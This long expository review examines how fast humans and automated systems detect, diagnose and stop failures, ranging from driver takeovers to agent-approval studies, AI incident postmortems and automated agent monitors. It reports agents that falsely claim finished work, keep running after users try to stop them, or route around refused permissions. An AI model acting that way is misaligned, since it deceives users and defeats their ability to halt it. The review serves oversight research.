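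Average takeover times for single groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, and having more time available added 1.35 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its average probably reflects how long people chose to wait more than how long they needed.

Drivers responded fastest in urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, where they averaged 2.25 seconds. The Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even the fastest group to respond.

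An average takeover time also gives little information about the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang point out in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from the slowest takeovers. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Eriksson and Stanton found that non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they recommended publishing the whole distribution. A safety margin based on the average would be too short for many of those drivers.

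Takeover time ends at the driver's first movement, and a driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane. Researchers judge the driving that follows by other measures, such as how sharply the driver brakes or how close the car comes to the obstacle, but they have not agreed on a standard set. The time to regain good control is therefore much harder to measure than the time to take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues summarise a review of eleven studies, which found that drivers with more time took over later but drove better. The review described less than seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver. The difference between seven seconds and 2.72 seconds gives a rough idea of how long it takes to look around, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out, which takeover time omits. Another review described ten seconds as adequate, and international rules for automated lane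 keeping also use that figure.

In most of these experiments the car detected the hazard and asked the driver to take over. Only 34 of the 520 group averages came from tests without a request, where drivers had to notice the hazard themselves. In studies that tested both conditions, drivers responded 0.58 seconds sooner with a request. Across all the studies, drivers without a request were faster, averaging 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, but they were more often supposed to be watching the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, found the research scattered and hard to compare.

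### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In tests lasting more than two hours, he had people watch a clock hand and report rare irregularities in its movement. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without mistakes. Psychologists call this decline in attention the *vigilance decrement*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

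Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of attempts to explain why people get worse at detecting signals the longer they watch. Watchers may become less able to distinguish signals from noise, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In terms of the CUSUM monitor, the first means that each observation provides less information, and the second means that the alarm threshold rises. An employer might lower the threshold again by making it easy to report a doubtful signal, but a watcher who can no longer see the difference probably needs a rest or a better display. According to *Beyond detection rate*, the share of signals caught is not enough to tell which has happened, so researchers also have to count false alarms.

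The decrement matters less when a fault gives repeated signals, because a watcher who misses one can catch the next. If a fault produces a signal every ten minutes and a fresh watcher catches 80% of signals, detection takes 12.5 minutes on average. If the catch rate falls by 15%, to 68%, detection takes 14.7 minutes. But if the only signal is a single command to delete a database, the same fall raises the chance of missing it from 20% to 32%.

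### Simulated control rooms

In a control room, the equipment usually raises the alarm and the operators have to work out what it means. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) tests this step with a simulated nuclear accident, a ruptured steam generator tube. The simulation pauses after an alarm, and operators choose which of four accidents has happened or answer "uncertain". It pauses again while they are cooling the reactor, and they answer questions about pressures, water levels and pumps. The answers can reveal that an operator did the right thing for the wrong reason, but they don't measure how quickly anyone reached the diagnosis. The pauses also give operators more time to think than a real accident would.

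*Managing the unexpected* (2025) times operators in a simulated plant. In one scenario, timing stops when they set a nitrogen valve to the correct value, which is a stricter test than a driver's first touch of the wheel. This time includes diagnosis, decision and action, so a slow response could mean that the operator misread the problem, or that they understood it but hesitated. The simulator also records how many alarms each person acknowledged or silenced, although people can silence an alarm without understanding it.

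That difference matters most when many alarms sound close together, as they did at Three Mile Island. If 100 alarms sound within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to read each one, reading them all takes nearly 17 minutes. If the important alarm is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the operator reaches it after about eight minutes on average. The equipment detected the fault at once, but the operator still has to find it among the other alarms. An operator who silences alarms to concentrate may also silence the important one.

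### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline much like the one Mackworth found.

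In the earlier case, a reviewer who caught 90% of a faulty agent's 31 mistakes let about 3 take effect. A reviewer as inattentive as these testers would let about 27 take effect.

Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was arguing for replacing the permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

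Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action. People who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents also did it more often than people who did not (70% compared with 43%). Volunteers reported their own behaviour, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broader finding that the survey showed no sign that worry leads to closer checking.

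Some requests are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not reveal what the command would do. For example, someone asked to approve a setup script sees its name but not the instructions inside it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

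### Interrupting and reviewing

Users can also let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent switched off approvals entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

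That may be right, but users can interrupt without having detected a fault. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) adds that people sometimes realise what they wanted, such as a particular brand of toothpaste, only when they see the agent choosing something else. To learn how often users catch faults, Anthropic would also need to know how many turns contained a fault.

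Half of all turns in Anthropic's data lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute often comes back to finished work. Reviewing that work can take longer than doing it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge answers produced by a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong. With the usual record of the agent's steps, participants took 3 minutes and 53 seconds per answer and judged 73% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A redesigned display saved 12 seconds and raised accuracy only to 77%, and it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers reminded participants to finish within five minutes, so without the reminder people might take longer and do better, or give up sooner.

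In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (the final result for one more was missing). They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went on the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. The 10.8 minutes is also not a typical detection time, because it leaves out the 43 defects that the programmers missed. In 79% of those failures, they had rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5.

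When the checks failed, participants readily recognised that the code was wrong. A visible failure seems to have made them more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks were done by six people, so the true drop may be smaller.

An agent may keep running after a person notices the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 60, the person had no timely chance to intervene. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent, redirect it or hand over to a person failed, and in 17 of those the agent kept going or its effects continued after the user tried to interrupt it. The collection contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attempts to stop an agent fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes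 that agents are built to look for another way when a user refuses permission, so one refusal may block a single command and leave the harmful task running.

### From the driving seat to the agent's user

A driver in a takeover experiment is already in the car, usually gets an unmistakable signal, and has a brake that works immediately. An agent's user may be in another room, and the agent may report that everything went well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often had agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that six of eight participants remained unsure when to check an agent even though they could take over its screen at any time. The driving figures are therefore useful mainly as a minimum for how long a person takes to respond after a clear alarm, when they are present and have the stop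 within reach.

The experiments with agents probably make people look better at noticing faults than they are. Two thirds of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks contained a defect, and half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong. Faults are presumably rarer in everyday work, and people who seldom find one have less reason to look. But the tasks were unfamiliar to the participants, and someone who knows the project may spot an odd result sooner. Skill also helped. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%.

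These designs largely leave out the decision stage as it occurs in an organisation. The driver, the tester and the programmer did not have to consult a manager, as the control-room staff at Marshall did, or persuade anyone to shut down a profitable service. The agent experiments also involved one person with one agent, so they don't measure how long a stop takes to reach thousands of copies. A company could measure both delays by planting a harmless fault in its own running system without telling the staff on duty, and timing the response until the last copy had stopped.

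## Why machine-learning failures take longer to diagnose

Engineers who receive a complaint about an AI model's answers, such as that a chatbot has become stupid, often can't be sure that anything is wrong. Even if something is, they don't know the cause, unlike researchers who plant a fault. Conventional software is easier to diagnose because it usually reports its own errors. One of Microsoft's monitors, for example, raises an alarm when more than 4% of the calls to a service fail within an hour, and attaches the error messages. In one incident, engineers could diagnose the problem as soon as they read the alarm, because a message showed that an application's secret keys had expired.

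### What makes the cause hard to find

A faulty model still returns fluent text, and the software around it records the request as a success. Microsoft's records include bugs in which a program ignores an error while installing a model, so an invalid model keeps answering requests.

Answers also vary from one run to the next because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then chooses partly at random. An engineer who tries a user's prompt once and gets a good answer has therefore learned very little. Even large tests can miss a moderate decline. Engineers would need to run about 4,200 tasks on each of the old and new versions to have an 80% chance of confirming that a coding agent's success rate has dropped from 60% to 57%.

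In an ordinary program, an engineer can eventually find the faulty line. A machine-learning model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and engineers can rarely identify which ones cause a faulty behavior. They have to compare versions of the model or search the training data for examples that might have caused it.

A model's answer also depends on the instructions the company adds to the user's message (the *system prompt*) and on the software that decides which server handles the request and how the model picks its words. A change to any of these can make the answers worse even if each part passes its own tests. An unexpected answer from one of Microsoft's models could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a software bug or a customer's misuse.

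People may disagree about whether a machine-learning system has a fault. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 is broken, but a chatbot that starts giving shorter answers may please some users and annoy others. Engineers then have to settle what counts as a fault before they can look for its cause.

### Four years of incidents at Microsoft

Microsoft's incident records give some idea of how much longer AI failures last. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* compares incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the company's generative AI services, such as those that run the GPT models, with incidents in its other cloud services. The times are in arbitrary units because Microsoft does not publish the actual durations.

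| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors raised | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors raised | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |
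| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents. (Elsewhere the study gives 1.83 without explaining the difference.) They took longer at every severity level, and regardless of whether a person or a monitor reported them. The researchers partly blame the difficulty of diagnosis, since one symptom can have many causes, but they did not time diagnosis separately from the remedy.

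The causes it lists are mostly familiar from other cloud services. For the serious incidents, the researchers read the engineers' notes and sorted the causes by hand:

- infrastructure, such as worn-out chips or network failures: 27.2%
- wrong or missing settings: 24.5%
- bugs in code: 21.5%
- incorrect use by customers: 14.1%
- mistakes by Microsoft's own operators: 12.7%

Infrastructure faults can last a long time even when everyone knows the cause. If a service runs out of capacity, engineers may have to install more machines, which the researchers note can be slow, so some of the extra time is probably spent on the fix. Only 14.5% of the serious incidents involved wrong or harmful output, or a filter that missed it or blocked good answers. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services.

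Many of the AI services were also new, with about 46% still in development or in preview (open to customers before the official release). New services tend to have fewer monitors and troubleshooting guides, and incidents with a guide ended sooner. Some of the gap may therefore have closed since 2024 as the services matured. The study does not give the share of preview services in the comparison group or compare finished AI services with finished services of other kinds.

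The researchers also mention that engineers often had to pass an AI incident from one team to another, but this explains little of the gap. Teams reassigned 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported and 9.3% of those that monitors raised, or about 11% overall. Even if other services never reassigned an incident, each reassignment would have to add about 4.2 units, nearly four times the length of an average AI incident, to account for the whole difference.

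People's reports probably matter more, because a monitor's alarm usually includes the name of the failing service and a link to a guide. But if that were the only difference between the two groups, incidents reported by people would have to last about six times as long as the others. Something else must also contribute, plausibly the difficulty of diagnosis.

The study may miss the hardest cases because it left out incidents that were still open and analysed causes only where the record explained them in detail. Incidents that engineers never managed to explain are therefore missing from the list of causes.

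Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing the code. Writing, testing and releasing new code takes time, so they looked for quicker fixes. About 15% of incidents ended with a rollback, 22% with improvised measures, 6% when engineers restarted a component or moved traffic elsewhere, and 20% without intervention. As many as 63% therefore ended in ways that don't generally require knowing the root cause. Some of the improvised fixes did need a partial diagnosis. In one case a malicious user had got round a limit on request size, and engineers had to identify the user before they could block the account.

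Monitors for AI services raise false alarms at a higher rate, but 89% of their alarms were still real, so false alarms are a smaller obstacle to stopping than they appear. By the earlier rule for unconfirmed alarms, an operator should stop at once unless a needless stop would do more than about eight times the harm done while someone confirms the alarm. For the other services, the threshold is about 25 times.

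### Ordinary causes and strange answers

Google's older experience also suggests that most faults in machine-learning systems are ordinary. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that keeps processing data and updating models. Most of the outages had no particular connection to machine learning and had more to do with spreading the work over many machines. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) puts the share inherent to machine learning at 30% and to distributed systems at 40%. The usual causes it lists are releases that nobody checked properly, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

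Papasian and Underwood counted causes but did not compare how long each kind took to find, so their result is compatible with slow diagnosis. It also predates the chatbots in Microsoft's records. Engineers can check many older models against *labelled data*, examples with known right answers, as McGlohon recommends before each new version goes into service. Open-ended conversation often has no known right answer to check against.

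An ordinary cause can take a long time to find if its only symptom is a strange answer. At Microsoft, worn-out chips, a routine hardware fault, made models produce gibberish, which a fault in the model could equally have caused. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a failure whose cause was outside the computer system. The example is based on a real outage, but Underwood changed the details and made the company an online yarn shop.

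One spring day, the yarn shop's support staff hear complaints about several days of "weird" search results, and the finance department notices that revenue is down. An engineer, Gabi, talks to both departments and to the people who build the models, run the servers and manage the shop. Nobody has changed the model's settings, and the servers report no errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier, and find that customers now want lighter yarn because of the warm weather. The supplier of lightweight yarn has run out, so the model recommends odd substitutes. The model works as it did before, so restoring an older version would not help.

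Gabi could find this only by reading what customers had typed. Underwood calls this a privacy risk, and recommends that engineers have no access to such data by default and that privacy experts review any exceptions. These controls are justified, but they slow diagnosis. He also expects the public to notice many failures first, because the quality of a model's answers is hard to monitor. Even the start of an outage can be uncertain, as Underwood says of the real case behind the story.

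### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in the software and settings that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the search for the causes in unusual detail. The table also includes details from the company's status notices. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are versions of Claude.

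| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing bug starts sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long documents |
| 25 August | A wrong setting starts corrupting some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens triggers a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips |
| 28 August | Anthropic rolls back the software that runs Opus 4.1 |
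| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic distributes traffic sends many more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Anthropic begins releasing a fix for the routing bug and rolls back the new token code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic rolls back the token code for Opus 3 |
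| 16 to 18 September | The routing fix reaches the last platforms |

Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Willison (2025) remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, a post on his software blog, that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which makes the company's caution understandable. Diagnosing the routing bug took about four weeks counted from the first complaints, or about one week counted from the start of the investigation, in which case most of the delay was in detection.

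The routing bug produced contradictory reports. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers and others got none. An engineer trying to reproduce the problem in August would have needed to start about 370 conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Even then, the answer might have looked fine, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic gives this recovery as one reason its tests missed the problem.

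Lorden's formula shows how much dilution delays detection. If 5% of answers are normally bad and the wrong servers double this to 10%, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only from 5% to 5.04%. A monitor that allows one false alarm per million checks would need about 8 million checks to detect the change. With 16% of requests affected, it would need about 21,500. Monitoring only the misrouted requests would take about 670 checks. Nobody knew in advance which requests those were, but a monitor could track many groups, such as one for each type of server. With 1,000 groups, and a threshold strict enough to offset the extra false alarms, it would need about 1,000 checks from the affected group. Engineers would also know which group to investigate first, which would shorten diagnosis.

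The compiler bug was hard to diagnose because a workaround for another problem had been hiding it. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced this to a mismatch in number formats. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But it had also been hiding the compiler bug, which affected a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain settings, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

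The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the new code there too as a precaution.

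Anthropic undid the harmful changes one model at a time. The wrong setting affected Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The company removed the new token code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but left it on Opus 3 for another eight days, until users' complaints led engineers to suspect the same bug there. If the company had rolled back the code on every model as soon as one showed the problem, it would have removed the code from Opus 3 eight days earlier and would not have needed to confirm the bug on each model.

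The routing problem also did not end everywhere on the day of the fix. On 9 September, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a company notice that gave 4 September as the end of the bug. According to the postmortem, the fix did not fully reach Anthropic's own platform until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. Actuation therefore took up to two weeks, although far fewer requests may have been misrouted by then.

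### Degraded and oddly behaving models in 2026

After these bugs, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Six months later, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, again noticed a decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes to the agent. The underlying model service was unaffected, so the promised tests may not have covered those changes.

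On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the agent thinks by default, because long pauses could make the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the old default. Engineers had little to diagnose, since the company had announced the change. It spent most of the 34 days deciding whether faster answers were worth the loss in quality.

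The search for a bug introduced on 26 March was more like the one in 2025. Anthropic had meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Instead, the agent lost its earlier reasoning at every later turn. It kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly. Human and automated reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it. A newer Claude model later found the bug when engineers gave it the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, so automated tools may shorten some of these searches.

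On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. It had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a decline. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%. They took the line out on 20 April.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions with the agent, containing more than 234,000 tool uses (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the agent had moved from studying the code before changing it towards changing it straight away. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. People outside the company who keep complete logs can therefore help detect a decline, but only the company can see which of its changes came just before it.

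OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the way the company had trained a model. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked it to include them. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since GPT-5.1's launch, but this did not seem alarming.

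The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. Dividing the data into groups helped here, as it had with Anthropic's servers. OpenAI then compared answers from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style also tended to favour answers with goblins or gremlins.

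The company had given that reward only in the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread to other settings. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced it by reusing some of the model's goblin-filled answers as examples. In March 2026 the company withdrew the Nerdy personality, and it also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool to counter it.

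About four months passed between the first measurement and the discovery of the link to the Nerdy personality. Mentioning goblins does little harm, so nobody had much reason to hurry, and a dangerous habit would presumably have received more attention. However, mentions of goblins are easy to count. A tendency to overstate the certainty of claims, for example, would be harder to measure and therefore harder to trace to a group of users or a reward.

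### When a rollback makes the diagnosis unnecessary

Anthropic ended the problem with Opus 4.1 in 56.5 hours, according to the notice that Willison quoted in August, and published its full explanation 20 days later. The company only had to suspect a recent release to roll it back.

When a company has made several recent changes, engineers may not know which one to undo. Suppose it has made ten changes in three weeks, one of them is harmful, and it takes a day to see whether undoing a change has helped. Undoing them one at a time takes 5.5 days on average to fix the problem. Undoing all ten at once takes one day, and the engineers can then look for the harmful one on test servers while users have the old version. The company temporarily loses the nine good changes, except for any security fixes, which it would have to keep.

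If a fault affects few answers, it may take far longer than a day to see whether a rollback has worked, because confirming that the fault is gone takes about as much evidence as detecting it did. The company then has to choose between undoing changes without confirmation, as Anthropic did on Sonnet 4, and leaving a suspected fault in place.

As at Knight Capital, a rollback does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. OpenAI would have had to go back to a model older than GPT-5.1 to get rid of the goblin habit, and even that might not have worked, because it thinks the habit may have begun earlier. It would also have lost every other improvement since then. An instruction in the prompt was quicker and did not depend on the cause, but it works only for behaviour that the company can describe and the model can avoid when told to. Neither remedy would have helped in Underwood's yarn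 shop, because the weather and the supplier had changed, not the model.

If a model is doing serious harm, the operator can switch it off once it is clear which system is responsible, so a slow diagnosis delays the restart rather than the stop. It may still delay the stop if managers expect it, because they will hesitate longer to switch off a service when they think the search for the cause will take three weeks rather than an hour. Keeping an older, sound model ready to run reduces this hesitation, since customers still have a service while the engineers look for the cause.

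## Tests of software that detects, explains and stops agent failures

Software can help engineers find bugs, as a Claude model did at Anthropic. Researchers have also tested how well it can detect that an agent has done harm, work out what went wrong and limit the damage. They usually test one job at a time, and usually tell the software that something has failed.

### Checking an agent after every step

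*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that covers the whole sequence from detection to actuation. The system, Agent Incident Response, pauses an AI agent after a step and checks whether the step has caused harm, following rules written in plain English. One rule, which applies only after the agent has used its tool for running code, checks for a sensitive system file copied into an unprotected folder. If the check finds a copy, the agent deletes it, makes sure that no others remain and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, which AIR uses to block similar plans before the agent acts on them.

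Whoever writes the rules settles diagnosis and decision in advance, so only detection and actuation happen during the incident. Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all running on the language model GPT-5. They gave each agent risky tasks and counted an incident whenever it did the harm. The agents often did no harm because they refused the task or could not complete it. The times are averages.

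| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Check | Containment and recovery | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49 s |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94 s |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36 s |

The check and the response together took between 17 and 38 seconds. The harm may have ended sooner, because the response includes repairs. For example, after pouring coffee over a television, the robot switches it off and then cleans up the spill.

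The agent waits during the check, so if AIR detects the harm, the agent has taken only one harmful step. One step is often enough to do permanent harm. Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident as irreversible, and these made up 445 of the 567 incidents. Some of them look easy to undo, such as faulty code that nobody has run yet, but a sensitive file can't be recalled once it is on the internet. Only a check before the step can prevent that kind of harm, so the agent writes rules for such checks after an incident. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Repeating the same tasks makes the rules look better than they would on new ones, but nine rules were enough, so each must have covered several tasks.

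Instructions written in advance also made the response faster and more reliable. Without them, the robot's agent had to work out its own remedy, and its success rate fell from 92% to 81% while its average response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds. The browser agent's success rate fell from 98% to 77%.

### Delays, false alarms and familiar hazards

The checks slow down harmless work too. Safe tasks took the robot's agent 40 seconds instead of 27, and the browser agent 91 seconds instead of 65. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks on a smaller, faster model while the agent works, with a short pause between steps. If the pause is shorter than the check, the agent may take another harmful step before the alarm.

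AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. The 50 robot tasks were a fair test because each closely resembled a dangerous one, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork. The 35 browser tasks are weaker evidence because the agent failed to complete 27 of them. Even if all 85 tasks are counted, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would set off 35 false alarms a day. If one task in 1,000 caused harm, only about one alarm in 36 would be real.

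A false alarm in AIR interrupts the agent and could also destroy a genuine email, because the rule for suspicious emails has the agent delete the message. An operator could let the software halt the agent at once but leave deletions to a person, which would keep the fast stop and make a false alarm less harmful.

The detection rates depend on knowing the hazards beforehand. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the test collections' descriptions of the risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, from three sample rules and some example tasks, detection of coding incidents fell from 96% to 85%. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous object. Others were so vague that they would raise more false alarms.

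Even the hand-written rules worked better for harmful actions than for poor work. AIR caught every incident in which the coding agent took a harmful action, such as posting a sensitive file online, and all 25 incidents it missed were flaws in code the agent had written. Xiao and colleagues say that in these cases the agent often hadn't produced the intended flaw, but their table still counts them as incidents. GPT-5 also made the checks and carried out the repairs, so a weakness in its judgement could cause an incident and then keep the checks from detecting it. The researchers propose sending doubtful cases to a person.

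### Finding the agent and the step that failed

When a system of several AI agents that exchange messages gets a task wrong, engineers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, which tests whether software can identify them, using records of failures from 127 such systems. Human experts labelled the 184 records, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). *Step accuracy* is the share of records in which the software picks exactly the labelled step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it picks a step by the right agent.

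The first results were poor, with step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of the test. By October 2026 *BLADE* (2026), a system for the same job, averaged 57.6% on steps and 66.8% on agents across five sets of records. Giving a language model the whole record and asking for the answer scored 52.0% on steps, so BLADE's design added 5.6 points. The five sets differ from the original two, so the figures give only a rough idea of progress.

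*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that the position of the labelled step can inflate these scores. If 40% of the labelled mistakes came at the first step, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40% without reading anything. The paper also cites studies that give reasons to doubt that a failure has a single decisive step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves failures of a lone agent out of its tests because they are easier and software already has little room to improve on them.

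An accuracy of 67% gives an engineer a useful lead, but an operator who stopped only the agent that *BLADE* named would leave the faulty one running in a third of cases. The operator can stop the whole group without knowing which agent is at fault, and the software can then look for the mistake while nothing is running.

### Finding the cause of a cloud failure

Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can cause errors in several others. In OpenRCA, a test of *root-cause analysis*, a language model must find the cause of such a failure from its records. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the test contains 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of data, and that the best model at first solved about 11%. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, a website that lists test scores, gives 34.9% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

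*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported much higher figures on 90 cases from eight collections, including OpenRCA and its successor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, searching the records with database queries, named the right component first in 85.6% of cases and took 45 seconds on average. The most accurate set-up reached 88.9% but took 277 seconds. Random guessing would score 5.5%. The task was easier than OpenRCA's, which gives a point only if every part of the answer is right.

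Bi and colleagues found that models did better when they chose what to examine. On three mid-range models, this approach scored between 65% and 77%, compared with 16% to 53% for published systems that impose part of the procedure. In one case, a shop's inventory program stopped receiving calls and so reported no errors, while the shopping-cart program that depended on it reported many. A system with a fixed procedure never opened the logs and identified the cart program as the cause. The models that searched freely found hundreds of messages about refused connections and identified the inventory program instead.

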